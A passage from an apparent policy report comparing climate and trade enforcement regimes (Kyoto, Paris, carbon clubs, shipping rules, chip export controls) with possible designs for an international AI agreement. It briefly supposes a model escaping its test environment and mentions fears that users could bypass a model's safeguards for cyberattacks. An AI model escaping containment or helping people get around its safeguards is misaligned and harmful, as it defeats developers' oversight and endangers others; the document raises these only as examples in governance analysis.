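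Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania also later lost their trading rights, and all four regained them after correcting their systems. They had a lot to lose because their industries had shrunk after the fall of communism, leaving them with far more permits than they needed. Barrett's figures, which exclude forests and other land use, show the difference between these countries and Canada.

| Country | Target, relative to base year | Emissions in 2005, relative to base year |
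|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | −8% | −47% |
| Lithuania | −8% | −54% |
| Romania | −8% | −46% |
| Ukraine | 0% | −55% |
| Greece | +25% | +27% |
| Canada | −6% | +25% |

Japan was already buying permits from Ukraine to meet its own target. A suspended government could not sell permits, but it could regain the income by hiring competent staff and repairing its records. The cases also count against Barrett's doubt that anyone would exclude a large seller. Buyers may have disliked the suspensions, but ten individuals made the decision under a rule that left them no choice.

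A government that neglected its inventory gained little (a low G in the earlier condition) and was almost certain (a high c) to lose its trading rights within months (a small t). A government that missed its emission target could save billions, and any penalty would come years later and depend on its own cooperation. The same ten people applied both sets of rules, so the quality of the committee explains little of the difference in results.

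Some of these countries might have repaired their records without the threat, since weak administration looks more like the lack of capacity the Chayeses describe than like cheating. The repairs made it possible to trust the permits, but they did not cut emissions. Many of the permits existed because factories had closed long before the treaty took effect.

Disputes were harder to resolve when they affected the size of a country's allowance. Croatia relied on a 2006 decision under the parent climate convention that had raised its baseline, but the enforcement branch refused to count the extra tonnes. Croatia appealed to the other Parties, arguing that it could not meet its target without those tonnes. The branch was still dealing with the case in 2010–2011, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties*.

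The bookkeeping cases are the better model for AI. An agreement could make each delivery of advanced chips depend on the buyer keeping an accurate register of its data centres. A country that let its register lapse would lose the next delivery within months, and could restore its access by correcting the record. As with permits, this would have little effect on a country that did not need the deliveries.

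### The last case

Liechtenstein had enough permits to cover its emissions for 2013–2020, but it missed the September 2023 deadline for retiring them (formally handing them in). Because it had retired none, all of its emissions counted as excess. UNFCCC's *Preliminary finding on question of implementation with respect to Liechtenstein* (2024) applied the usual penalty, deducting 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the third period for each of the 1,558,777 excess tonnes, or about 2 million tonnes in total. But governments had not agreed on a third period, so there was no allowance to deduct from.

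Liechtenstein blamed staff changes and gaps in knowledge, according to UNFCCC's *Final Decision*. The branch let it retire the permits late and closed the case in September 2025. UNFCCC's *Report on the meeting* (2025) records that the branch expected no further work and recommended that the Parties consider the committee's future, including its possible termination. By then, governments had moved to voluntary pledges under the Paris Agreement.

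## Reporting and review without penalties: the Paris Agreement

In December 2015 governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which replaced Kyoto's negotiated targets and penalties with pledges that each country writes for itself. Its goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and to try for 1.5°C. Countries must announce their pledges and report what they have done, but they face no penalty for falling short.

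### What the treaty requires

Under Article 4, every Party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. It must also take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge, but it does not have to achieve it. A country that pledges to cut its emissions by 30%, makes a serious effort and manages 10% has not clearly broken the treaty, while a country that cuts its emissions by 40% but never submits a report has.

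Article 13 sets up the reporting system, called the enhanced transparency framework. Every two years, each government submits an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track its pledge. Rich countries also report the money and technology they have given to poorer ones. Technical experts check the report and list areas for improvement, but they may not judge whether the pledge is adequate. Other governments then question the country in writing and at a meeting. EnviroNews Nigeria describes the system's principles as facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty. C2ES (2025), an American climate policy organization, notes that this is the first time developed and developing countries have reported under a single system. The least developed countries and small island states may choose when to report.

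Article 14 adds a global stocktake every five years, which measures countries' collective progress without singling any out. The first ended in December 2023, and governments were supposed to draw on it for the pledges due in February 2025. The next is due in 2028, according to National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*.

### A committee that cannot punish

Article 15 creates a committee of 12 experts, the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC), and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It opens a case on its own initiative when a Party has not:

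- submitted a pledge or kept a current one on the public register
- submitted a mandatory report on its emissions, its progress or, for rich countries, the support it has given
- taken part in the questioning by other governments
- submitted, if it is a rich country, the required information about its future climate finance

With a government's consent, the committee can also take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in that government's reports. A government may refer itself to the committee, but it cannot bring a complaint against another government, which the Montreal Protocol allows.

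When the committee opens a case itself, it is not allowed to examine the content of a pledge or report, so it cannot open a case over a very weak pledge that was submitted on time. In the cases it does open, it can talk to the government, help the country find money, recommend an action plan or publish a finding that a report is missing.

### Late pledges and missing reports

Most countries missed the deadline of 10 February 2025 for new pledges. PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) shows that only 24 of the 195 Parties had submitted one by early April, six of them late. Compliance was better for the first transparency reports, due at the end of 2024, although 48 of the roughly 120 Parties with a mandatory deadline missed it. The committee opened 208 cases, and some countries had two because they missed both deadlines. The annual report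 and PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) show how the numbers fell.

| Date | Parties without a new pledge | Parties missing mandatory reports |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) attributes this progress to the committee's letters, reminders and consultations. These efforts may have helped, but only eight pledges arrived in the three months after the committee decided to open the cases. Seventy-five arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the annual climate conference in Brazil, where attending without a pledge would have been embarrassing.

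Governments told the committee that they lacked staff, money or a working system for measuring emissions, or that they had been through wars and changes of government. The Chayeses thought honest failures like these were typical. But the European Union and China also submitted their pledges about nine months late, and neither lacked staff. The European Union was still arguing over its target.

By July 2026, 12 Parties had answered none of the committee's messages. Its members disagreed about whether to name them and postponed the question until September. The committee hesitated even to publish names, which is the Financial Action Task Force's main penalty. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that Oman, one of the 45 countries without a pledge, published one after the July meeting.

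The reviews are also running late. Experts had completed 84 by July 2026. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026, but 108 Parties will still be waiting for other governments to question them about their first reports. The committee has not yet agreed on what counts as a significant and persistent inconsistency, and it holds its consultations by video because it lacks money.

### The gap between pledges and the goal

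The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the treaty's temperature goal every year. Its 2026 report, as covered in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), finds that emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if governments carried out every current pledge. They would need to fall by 45% for a roughly even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, after a temporary overshoot. The pledges would lead to about 2.6°C of warming this century and current policies to 2.8°C.

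The gap between what governments have pledged and what their policies are likely to deliver appeared to narrow in 2026. But UNEP attributes this largely to the US withdrawal, which removed the country's pledge from the calculation. Other countries' policies had made little overall progress towards the pledges.

The annual conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, failed to agree on its main decision. It also failed to agree on guidance about what pledges should contain and postponed the matter to the next session (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). Carbon Brief's subject-by-subject account of the negotiations, *COP31* (2026), has no section on compliance.

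### An experiment on pledge and review

In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review by peers changes behaviour. They had 195 German students play a game in groups of five. Each player had five cheap chips worth €0.10 and 15 expensive ones worth €1, and every chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the risk of that loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100.

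Above the threshold, an expensive chip was worth €0.45 to each player (the €0.05 payment plus 2% of €20), or €2.25 to the group. But it cost the contributor €1, so each player was tempted to keep it and let the others contribute.

The groups first chose a target, then each player made a non-binding pledge and contributed in two stages. Ten groups played without review. In the other 29, players graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

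Review changed promises more than actions. Players proposed targets about 13 chips higher when they knew that grading would follow the pledges or come at the end, and higher targets led to higher pledges. But contributions fell short of pledges in every version of the game. Contributions were highest with grading at the end, where they were 19% above those of groups without review and the average risk of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. That would be a valuable improvement, but with only ten groups in each version, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

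A few selfish players did a lot of damage, because others saw their low contributions and reduced their own. The six worst groups had an average of 1.7 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the 11 best groups had only one such player in total.

Students playing for a few euros are a rough stand-in for governments. Barrett and Dannenberg think reality is probably harder, because many more than five countries are involved and their pledges take different forms that are difficult to compare. On the other hand, the students played the real game only once. A government that gets a bad review has to face the same governments again the following year, which could make it care more about its reputation. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and recommended combining it with other measures, such as trade arrangements and what became the Kigali Amendment.

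### The case for Paris

Defenders of the agreement argue that penalties would have produced a smaller treaty or weaker pledges. Paris has 194 Parties, including China and India, which had no emission limits under Kyoto. Governments expect each pledge to go further than the last, so a country can start with what its politics allow and do more as clean technology becomes cheaper. Voters, investors and courts can then hold the government to its published pledge without the consent of any other country.

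Emissions have risen less than expected since the agreement. Around the time of the Paris conference, forecasts pointed to 3–3.5°C of warming this century. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to Paris, because solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

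Courts have sometimes been effective enforcers. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that parts of the country's climate law left too much of the burden to later generations. The court relied on the German constitution but used the Paris temperature goal to interpret it. The government then raised its 2030 target from a 55% cut in emissions to 65%. In the Netherlands, the Supreme Court in 2019 upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. That case began before the Paris Agreement and rested mainly on human rights law, so the treaty contributed little to the outcome.

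The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, strengthened this argument on 23 July 2025 with a unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. The court held that pledges must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and must together be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Each government must also make its best efforts to carry out its own pledge. A country that fails to take reasonable care breaks international law and may owe compensation. The court also found that customary law requires countries outside the climate treaties to prevent serious harm to the climate.

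The opinion gives lawyers a much stronger argument than the text of the treaty alone, but it is not binding. To get a binding judgment, one country would have to sue another that accepts the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. Domestic courts can order their own governments to act, but only where judges are independent and the law gives them grounds. Court enforcement is therefore weakest against some of the largest emitters.

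### The American withdrawals

The United States has left the agreement twice. President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, but Parties could not give notice until the treaty had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year to leave. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election, and the country rejoined under President Biden the following February. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the country left a year later.

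The United States faced no penalty under the treaty for either departure. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) forecast that the second departure would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in its warming projections. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The government also asked UNEP to remove American data from its 2025 report, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, but UNEP refused.

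No other country has followed the United States out of the agreement. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, free riders led other players to give less, but emissions in the European Union, India and Russia fell in 2025, according to preliminary figures. The lack of penalties may have helped the agreement survive, since the remaining members had no costly punishment to carry out or argue over. But it also left them with no way to make the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, reconsider.

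### A reporting duty for AI

An AI agreement limited to reporting would be the easiest kind to negotiate, and it could be useful. If one developer's model escaped from its test environment, a prompt report could help others fix the same weakness. Common definitions of an incident or a large training run would also make it easier to agree on limits later. But the first transparency reports under the Paris Agreement came nine years after it was signed, and dozens of governments were late. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A report that arrived a year late would describe systems that developers had already replaced.

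Emissions reports also reveal little of military value, since a country gains no advantage from knowing how much coal its rival burned. But if it learns that the rival is about to train an AI model with ten times the usual compute, it may speed up its own work, so disclosure could intensify a race that the agreement was meant to slow. Even an incident report can reveal what a model can do or describe an unrepaired software flaw. Governments would have good reasons to leave such details out, and other members could not easily distinguish legitimate secrecy from cheating.

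An AI agreement could reduce this problem by asking countries to report their compute in broad ranges, or to report an incident at once and its technical details later. Sensitive reports could go to a small confidential office, much as nuclear inspectors keep what they learn about a country's facilities private. But confidentiality would weaken the domestic pressure that the Paris Agreement relies on, because voters, journalists and courts cannot hold a government to a report they never see.

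Finke assumes that the great powers in an agreement to cap training compute would have little material reason to comply, and that a violation would mainly damage their reputations. Outsiders can check a country's emissions inventory against its fuel sales and satellite measurements, but they could easily miss a secret training run, which would leave the country's reputation intact. Without inspections, a reporting duty would mostly inform members about countries that were already willing to be open.

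## Trade pressure for climate and shipping rules: carbon clubs and border charges

A country that leaves the Paris Agreement still benefits from the remaining members' emissions cuts, but those members can restrict trade with it. Economists have long proposed using trade this way to enforce climate policy from outside the climate treaties.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known proposal is in *Climate Clubs*, by the economist Nordhaus (2015). Members of the club would keep the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level, such as $25, using a tax, a permit market or both. They would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The rate would be the same for shoes as for steel, however much carbon dioxide was emitted in making them.

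Without such a penalty, Nordhaus expects countries to do little to cut emissions. In his simplified model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. If a tonne does $50 of damage, a country with 4% of world output charges $2. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price is about 12% of the price that would be best for the world.

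Voluntary coalitions barely improve on this. Two countries can both gain by charging for the damage they do to each other, but each new member raises the price that every member has to charge, so a country saves more by dropping out. If the countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs and charge a fifth of the ideal price.

Nordhaus then used a computer model of the climate and the world economy to test tariffs from zero to 10% with target prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100. A fairly low tariff produced high participation when the target price was about $50 or less.

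Participation falls at higher prices because the cost of cutting emissions rises much faster than the price, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. A country makes its cheapest cuts first, so in the model doubling the price doubles the cuts and quadruples their cost. In the invented example below, a country gains $2 from each tonne it cuts, and every percentage point of tariff costs it $500 million a year.

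| Carbon price | Tonnes cut (million) | Cost of cuts ($ million) | Own benefit ($ million) | Net cost of joining ($ million) | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 20 | 125 | 40 | 85 | 0.2% |
| $25 | 40 | 500 | 80 | 420 | 0.8% |
| $50 | 80 | 2,000 | 160 | 1,840 | 3.7% |
| $100 | 160 | 8,000 | 320 | 7,680 | 15.4% |

Downs and colleagues make the same argument about deep agreements, but they apply it to cheating on an agreement rather than joining one. The argument suggests that a tariff big enough to get countries to report AI incidents might not get them to accept a cap on training.

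### If outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus's results depend on the assumption that all countries agree in advance not to retaliate against the club's tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, doubt that any country would keep that promise, since the fear of retaliation normally stops countries from raising tariffs.

In the earlier example of 21 countries, joining had a net cost of $60 million and each lost trading partner cost $10 million, so the tipping point for joining was 13 other members. A tariff war between a club and its outsiders works the same way.

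Now suppose that outsiders may not retaliate. A member might gain $2 million from taxing each outsider's goods, while each outsider loses $12 million to every member. If k other countries are inside, joining pays when

2 × (20 − k) + 12k > 60

which is true once k is more than two. The ban on retaliation therefore cuts the tipping point from 13 other members to two. With other values, Barrett and Dannenberg's model can make joining worthwhile for every country from the start, but never if outsiders can retaliate. In that case the club either has a tipping point or attracts nobody.

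They also tested the link between trade and a public good in a laboratory experiment. Players voted on whether to make cooperation on trade depend on contributing to the public good. In one version, a single vote for the link imposed it on the whole group, and each player then chose separately whether to contribute. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point.

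Groups in which one vote was enough tried the link more often than groups that needed a majority, but their attempts succeeded less often. The majority rule produced better results overall, especially when cooperation on trade was worth relatively little compared with the public good. Linking could also leave a group worse off, since a failed attempt can damage trade without supplying the public good. These were laboratory groups, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to real trade wars. But the experiment supports a minimum participation clause, and is evidence against a large economy imposing a club tariff alone and hoping that others will join.

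### The European Union's carbon border charge

The European Union did act alone, but with a much narrower measure. Its factories must hold a permit for each tonne they emit, which gives foreign competitors without a carbon price an advantage. The carbon border adjustment mechanism is meant to remove that advantage. It covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since the definitive phase began in January 2026, they also owe money.

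The European importer pays the charge, not the foreign producer or its government, though the importer will try to pass the cost back to the producer. It buys certificates for the emissions from making the goods, at a price tied to the price of EU permits. Certificates for goods imported in 2026 go on sale only in February 2027. The charge starts small because European producers still receive many permits free and importers get a matching reduction. The free permits for these industries end in 2034. Most small importers are exempt.

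The importer can deduct from the charge any carbon price already paid in the country of production. Suppose a steelmaker emits 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to fill an order, EU permits cost €80 a tonne, and the steelmaker has paid €20 a tonne at home. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160,000 minus €40,000, or €120,000. If the steelmaker's government raises its own carbon price to €80, the importer owes nothing. The total carbon cost of the steel is still €160,000, but the exporting country's treasury now collects all of it, which gives a finance ministry a strong reason to introduce a carbon price.

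Several governments have moved in that direction. Turkey, which sells about 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. In May 2025, the United Kingdom agreed to work towards linking its permit market with the EU's, which would exempt its exporters from the EU's border charge. China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and India and Brazil have also created carbon markets. Turkey is probably the clearest case of European influence. China's case is less clear because it had planned for years to extend its market beyond power stations and sells most of its steel at home.

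India, China and Russia have called the EU's carbon border charge protectionist. Russia filed a WTO complaint in May 2025, and Indian ministers have threatened to retaliate. The United States negotiated, and in an August 2025 trade statement the European Commission promised to seek "additional flexibilities" in how it applies the charge. Before the definitive phase began, opponents had mostly relied on complaints and negotiation rather than retaliatory tariffs. Importers have not yet bought their first certificates, so it is too early to judge how well the charge works or how long its opponents will hold off on retaliating.

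The border charge works differently from Nordhaus's tariff, though people often describe it as a first step towards a climate club. The charge depends on the emissions from particular goods, so a clean steelworks in a country with no climate policy pays little. A club tariff would hit that steelworks as hard as any other exporter, because it is aimed at the government. If a country sells the EU €10 billion of goods a year, including €500 million of steel, a 3% club tariff costs €300 million, while a border charge worth 15% of the steel's price costs €75 million. The border charge is also easier to defend under WTO law, as equal treatment of domestic and foreign goods, whereas a tariff on all of an outsider's exports would probably break the WTO's basic tariff rules.

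The narrow base also lets exporters avoid the charge without cutting emissions, by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere. A government can respond to the charge by pricing carbon only in the few industries that sell to the EU.

For AI, a border charge would need a measure of how much a developer had saved by skipping safety work, and no such measure exists. A club tariff would not need one because it could fall on ordinary goods, but it would do much wider damage to trade, so members would be less willing to impose it.

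### The shipping vote

Shipping looked like a better candidate for a worldwide carbon charge because ships have to enter ports. Governments agreed on a standard for oil tankers to reduce pollution at sea, and Barrett and Dannenberg note that it spread partly because coastal states had good reason to keep tankers that did not meet it out of their ports.

In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework that combined a fuel standard with a price on emissions. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units," and the money would help developing countries clean up their shipping. The vote was 63 to 16, and researchers at University College London expected the IMO to adopt the framework in October (UCL, 2025). Adoption needed a two-thirds majority (SWZ Maritime, *IMO postpones decision on shipping's net-zero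 framework*, 2025).

The United States had walked out of the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures." According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, it repeated the threat in August and specified in October that countries supporting the framework could face visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. Ships & Ports' *U.S. Threatens Tariffs to Torpedo IMO's Net-Zero Shipping Deal* reports that the Netherlands confirmed American officials had warned it directly.

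*Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek, cites nine diplomats who described harsher threats made in private. An Asian ambassador was told that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore at American ports. Caribbean diplomats were told that the United States might bar them from entering. The diplomats said the most forceful language was aimed at small or poor countries that depend on the United States. The American government denied making personal threats or intimidating anyone, but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries.

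On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to postpone the decision for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). China, which had supported the charge in April, voted for the delay. Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025) reports that Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had also supported the charge, abstained. The framework's supporters had cast 80% of the votes in April, but only 46% of the votes in October were against the delay.

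The threats may not fully explain the shift. Some governments had their own concerns about the cost of cleaner fuel, and voting to postpone is easier than voting to reject. The UCL researchers, quoted in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, thought American and Saudi pressure was central but found the full explanation hard to determine. China also voted for delay, and it is unlikely to have done so out of fear that its sailors would lose shore leave.

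Some of the lost support returned the following spring. At the IMO committee's next meeting, 59 countries backed the framework as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *UCL Sees Pendulum Swinging Back to NZF Favour*. Five countries had switched back to supporting it and ten had moved from abstention to support, while two had gone the other way. These shifts are what one would expect if some governments had given way to pressure in October without changing their minds. But there was also less at stake in the spring, because governments weren't being asked for a final decision. The US State Department described the same meeting as "a total collapse in support" for the original proposal, because the committee had agreed to discuss alternatives (Pigott (2026), in *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*).

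The framework still had far less than two-thirds support. When the committee met again in the first week of December 2026, it did not reconvene the session meant to decide on adoption. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Governments instead agreed on an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

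The outline is weaker than the framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two tiers of emission targets with a single one that splits at an unspecified later date, and leaves the targets undecided. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into a fund. If those investments earn a return, a company could profit from missing its target. The United States proposes a voluntary reward scheme with no mandatory charge.

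### Why blocking a rule was easier

The United States used the same kind of pressure that Nordhaus wanted a club to use, but against countries that supported a climate rule. Blocking the framework was much easier than enforcing it would have been, because the United States only had to change how some countries voted on one day, not what countries did at sea for the next 25 years. With 106 countries voting, adoption needed 71 votes, so 36 opponents were enough to stop it.

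In the terms used earlier, the chance of being caught, p, was close to one because governments could see how others voted. The threatened loss, L, was large for a small country and would follow quickly. The gain from defying the threat, G, was small because one vote from a Caribbean island would rarely decide the outcome. The framework's own penalties did not exist yet, so they could not protect anyone who voted for it.

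Shipping rules can also be blocked after a successful vote if countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage object in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Many shipowners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia, and both countries opposed the framework in December 2026, according to an observer cited in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. A rule of this kind helps ensure that a treaty covers enough ships, but it also lets a hostile power focus its pressure on a few governments.

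Supporters of an AI agreement should expect the same treatment if either leading AI power opposes it. Many governments depend on the United States or China for trade, security or technology, and a threat made before the vote would do the threatening country little harm if it worked. A group of willing countries could reduce the risk by writing the agreement among themselves and opening it to others later, since outsiders would then have no vote to block. They could also promise to compensate members that suffer retaliation. Compensation would be affordable if the targets were a few small economies, but much less so if the target were Japan or the European Union.

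## Withholding chips, cloud computing and AI models from countries outside an agreement

If a group of willing countries wrote an AI agreement among themselves, they would still need a way to bring in others later. They could withhold trade, as the Montreal Protocol's members did. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to supply outsiders with advanced chips, the machines that make them, rented computing power or finished models. They could also refuse to buy outsiders' AI products.

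Substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol, because countries that replaced CFCs with something harmless were doing what its members wanted. They would weaken an AI agreement, since a country outside it could escape the restrictions by replacing the withheld chips with its own.

### Chips and chipmaking machines

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply of AI chips with that of nuclear equipment. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on only one to three companies, which are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

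According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a few companies matter most. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the specialized memory in AI chips.

A ban on chip sales works slowly, because chips already delivered keep running. Belfield argues that countries cannot protect themselves by stockpiling, since each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a country that had just enough compute to train a frontier model when deliveries stopped would have a quarter of the necessary compute after one year and a sixteenth after two.

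That argument holds only if frontier AI keeps advancing. If an agreement caps training, a stockpile of chips big enough to break the cap when the chip ban begins will still be big enough two years later. Withholding chips is therefore a better threat in an agreement that lets members keep advancing under safety rules than in one that makes everybody stop.

Withholding chipmaking machines takes even longer to have an effect, because existing factories keep producing, but it limits a country's output for many years. The main way around it is to build a domestic industry. China is trying to build one for nearly every major part of the supply chain, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

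Chips are much easier to smuggle than the factories that make them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold. In 2024, Belfield thought there was fairly little smuggling. By April 2026, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described a grey market growing faster than the system meant to contain it.

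New hardware could make a ban take effect faster and be harder to evade. One idea is to send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply, since the reply from a chip moved from Europe to China will arrive slightly late. Another is to make chips that need a regularly renewed digital licence, so that members could disable them remotely after delivery. But Ansari cites estimates that such controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. By then, chip manufacturing may be less concentrated.

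### Rented computing power

A country without advanced chips can rent them from a cloud provider. A member government could order its providers to close a customer's account almost immediately, leaving the customer with no hardware to use. The customer could then rent through a front company or split its work among several providers. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

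If countries outside the agreement can rent chips, a ban on selling them chips hurts them less, so they have less reason to join. Allowing rental may still be a sensible concession, because the chips stay in a member's territory, where inspectors can monitor them and the provider can switch them off. A hospital in a non-member country could keep using AI while its government remained unable to build a large data centre.

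### Finished models and the June 2026 withdrawal

The companies with the most capable closed models run them on servers they own or rent, so they can withdraw access within hours, as an American order showed.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*), the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day, Fortune (2026) reported. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had previously applied export controls to chips but never to an AI model.

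The government cited national security, apparently fearing that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that the order simultaneously cut off customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms, and that some businesses had to stop work halfway through a task. At first the United States made no exception for allies, and it published no criteria for its decision. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

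The case is good evidence that access to models can be cut off quickly, but it offers little evidence on whether a cut-off can change a government's policy, because the US government had not asked any foreign government to do anything. It also shows the damage a poorly targeted cut-off can do. Americans lost access along with everyone else, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on systems that might disappear overnight. An agreement that withheld models would need published conditions for restoring access and a way to identify users by country.

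Users can also get around such restrictions. American companies officially bar users in China, but Chinese researchers commonly reach the companies' models through servers in other countries, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). No government can recall an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, once copies are in circulation.

### Imports of AI products

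Under the Montreal Protocol, customs officers could stop a refrigerator that contained CFCs. Members of an AI agreement could similarly close their markets to AI products from nonmember countries, whose developers would lose revenue as soon as the rule took effect. They would lose the most if the members included the biggest markets. But AI products would be harder to identify, since a firm can run a nonmember's model on its own computers or sell the service under its own name.

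MacCarthy suggests that the United States could require cloud providers and websites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, to confirm that foreign open-weight models have passed safety tests before hosting them. Most companies would probably comply because they want convenient, lawful access. A determined user could still download a model from a website in another country and keep running it without any supplier.

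Import restrictions would work better against a foreign company that sells a service to member countries than against one that gives its models away. They would do little to stop a government from training a dangerous model for its own use.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes to turn the American-led chip controls into a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international AI agency would set safety standards and certify whether countries meet them. Members of the agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. If the country later complied, they could reassess it and resume sales.

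The ban would be narrow, like a CITES suspension, because it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Belfield would begin with a registry of chips and their owners. Only six companies would need to report to it at first. The next steps would be records of who is responsible for each chip, then security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only after these steps.

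Belfield acknowledges several objections to the ban. It would give countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. It would divide the world into states that may and may not have a powerful technology, and large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. China might see it as another hostile measure. He answers that existing controls already shut China out, whereas his agreement would offer it a way back in.

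### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

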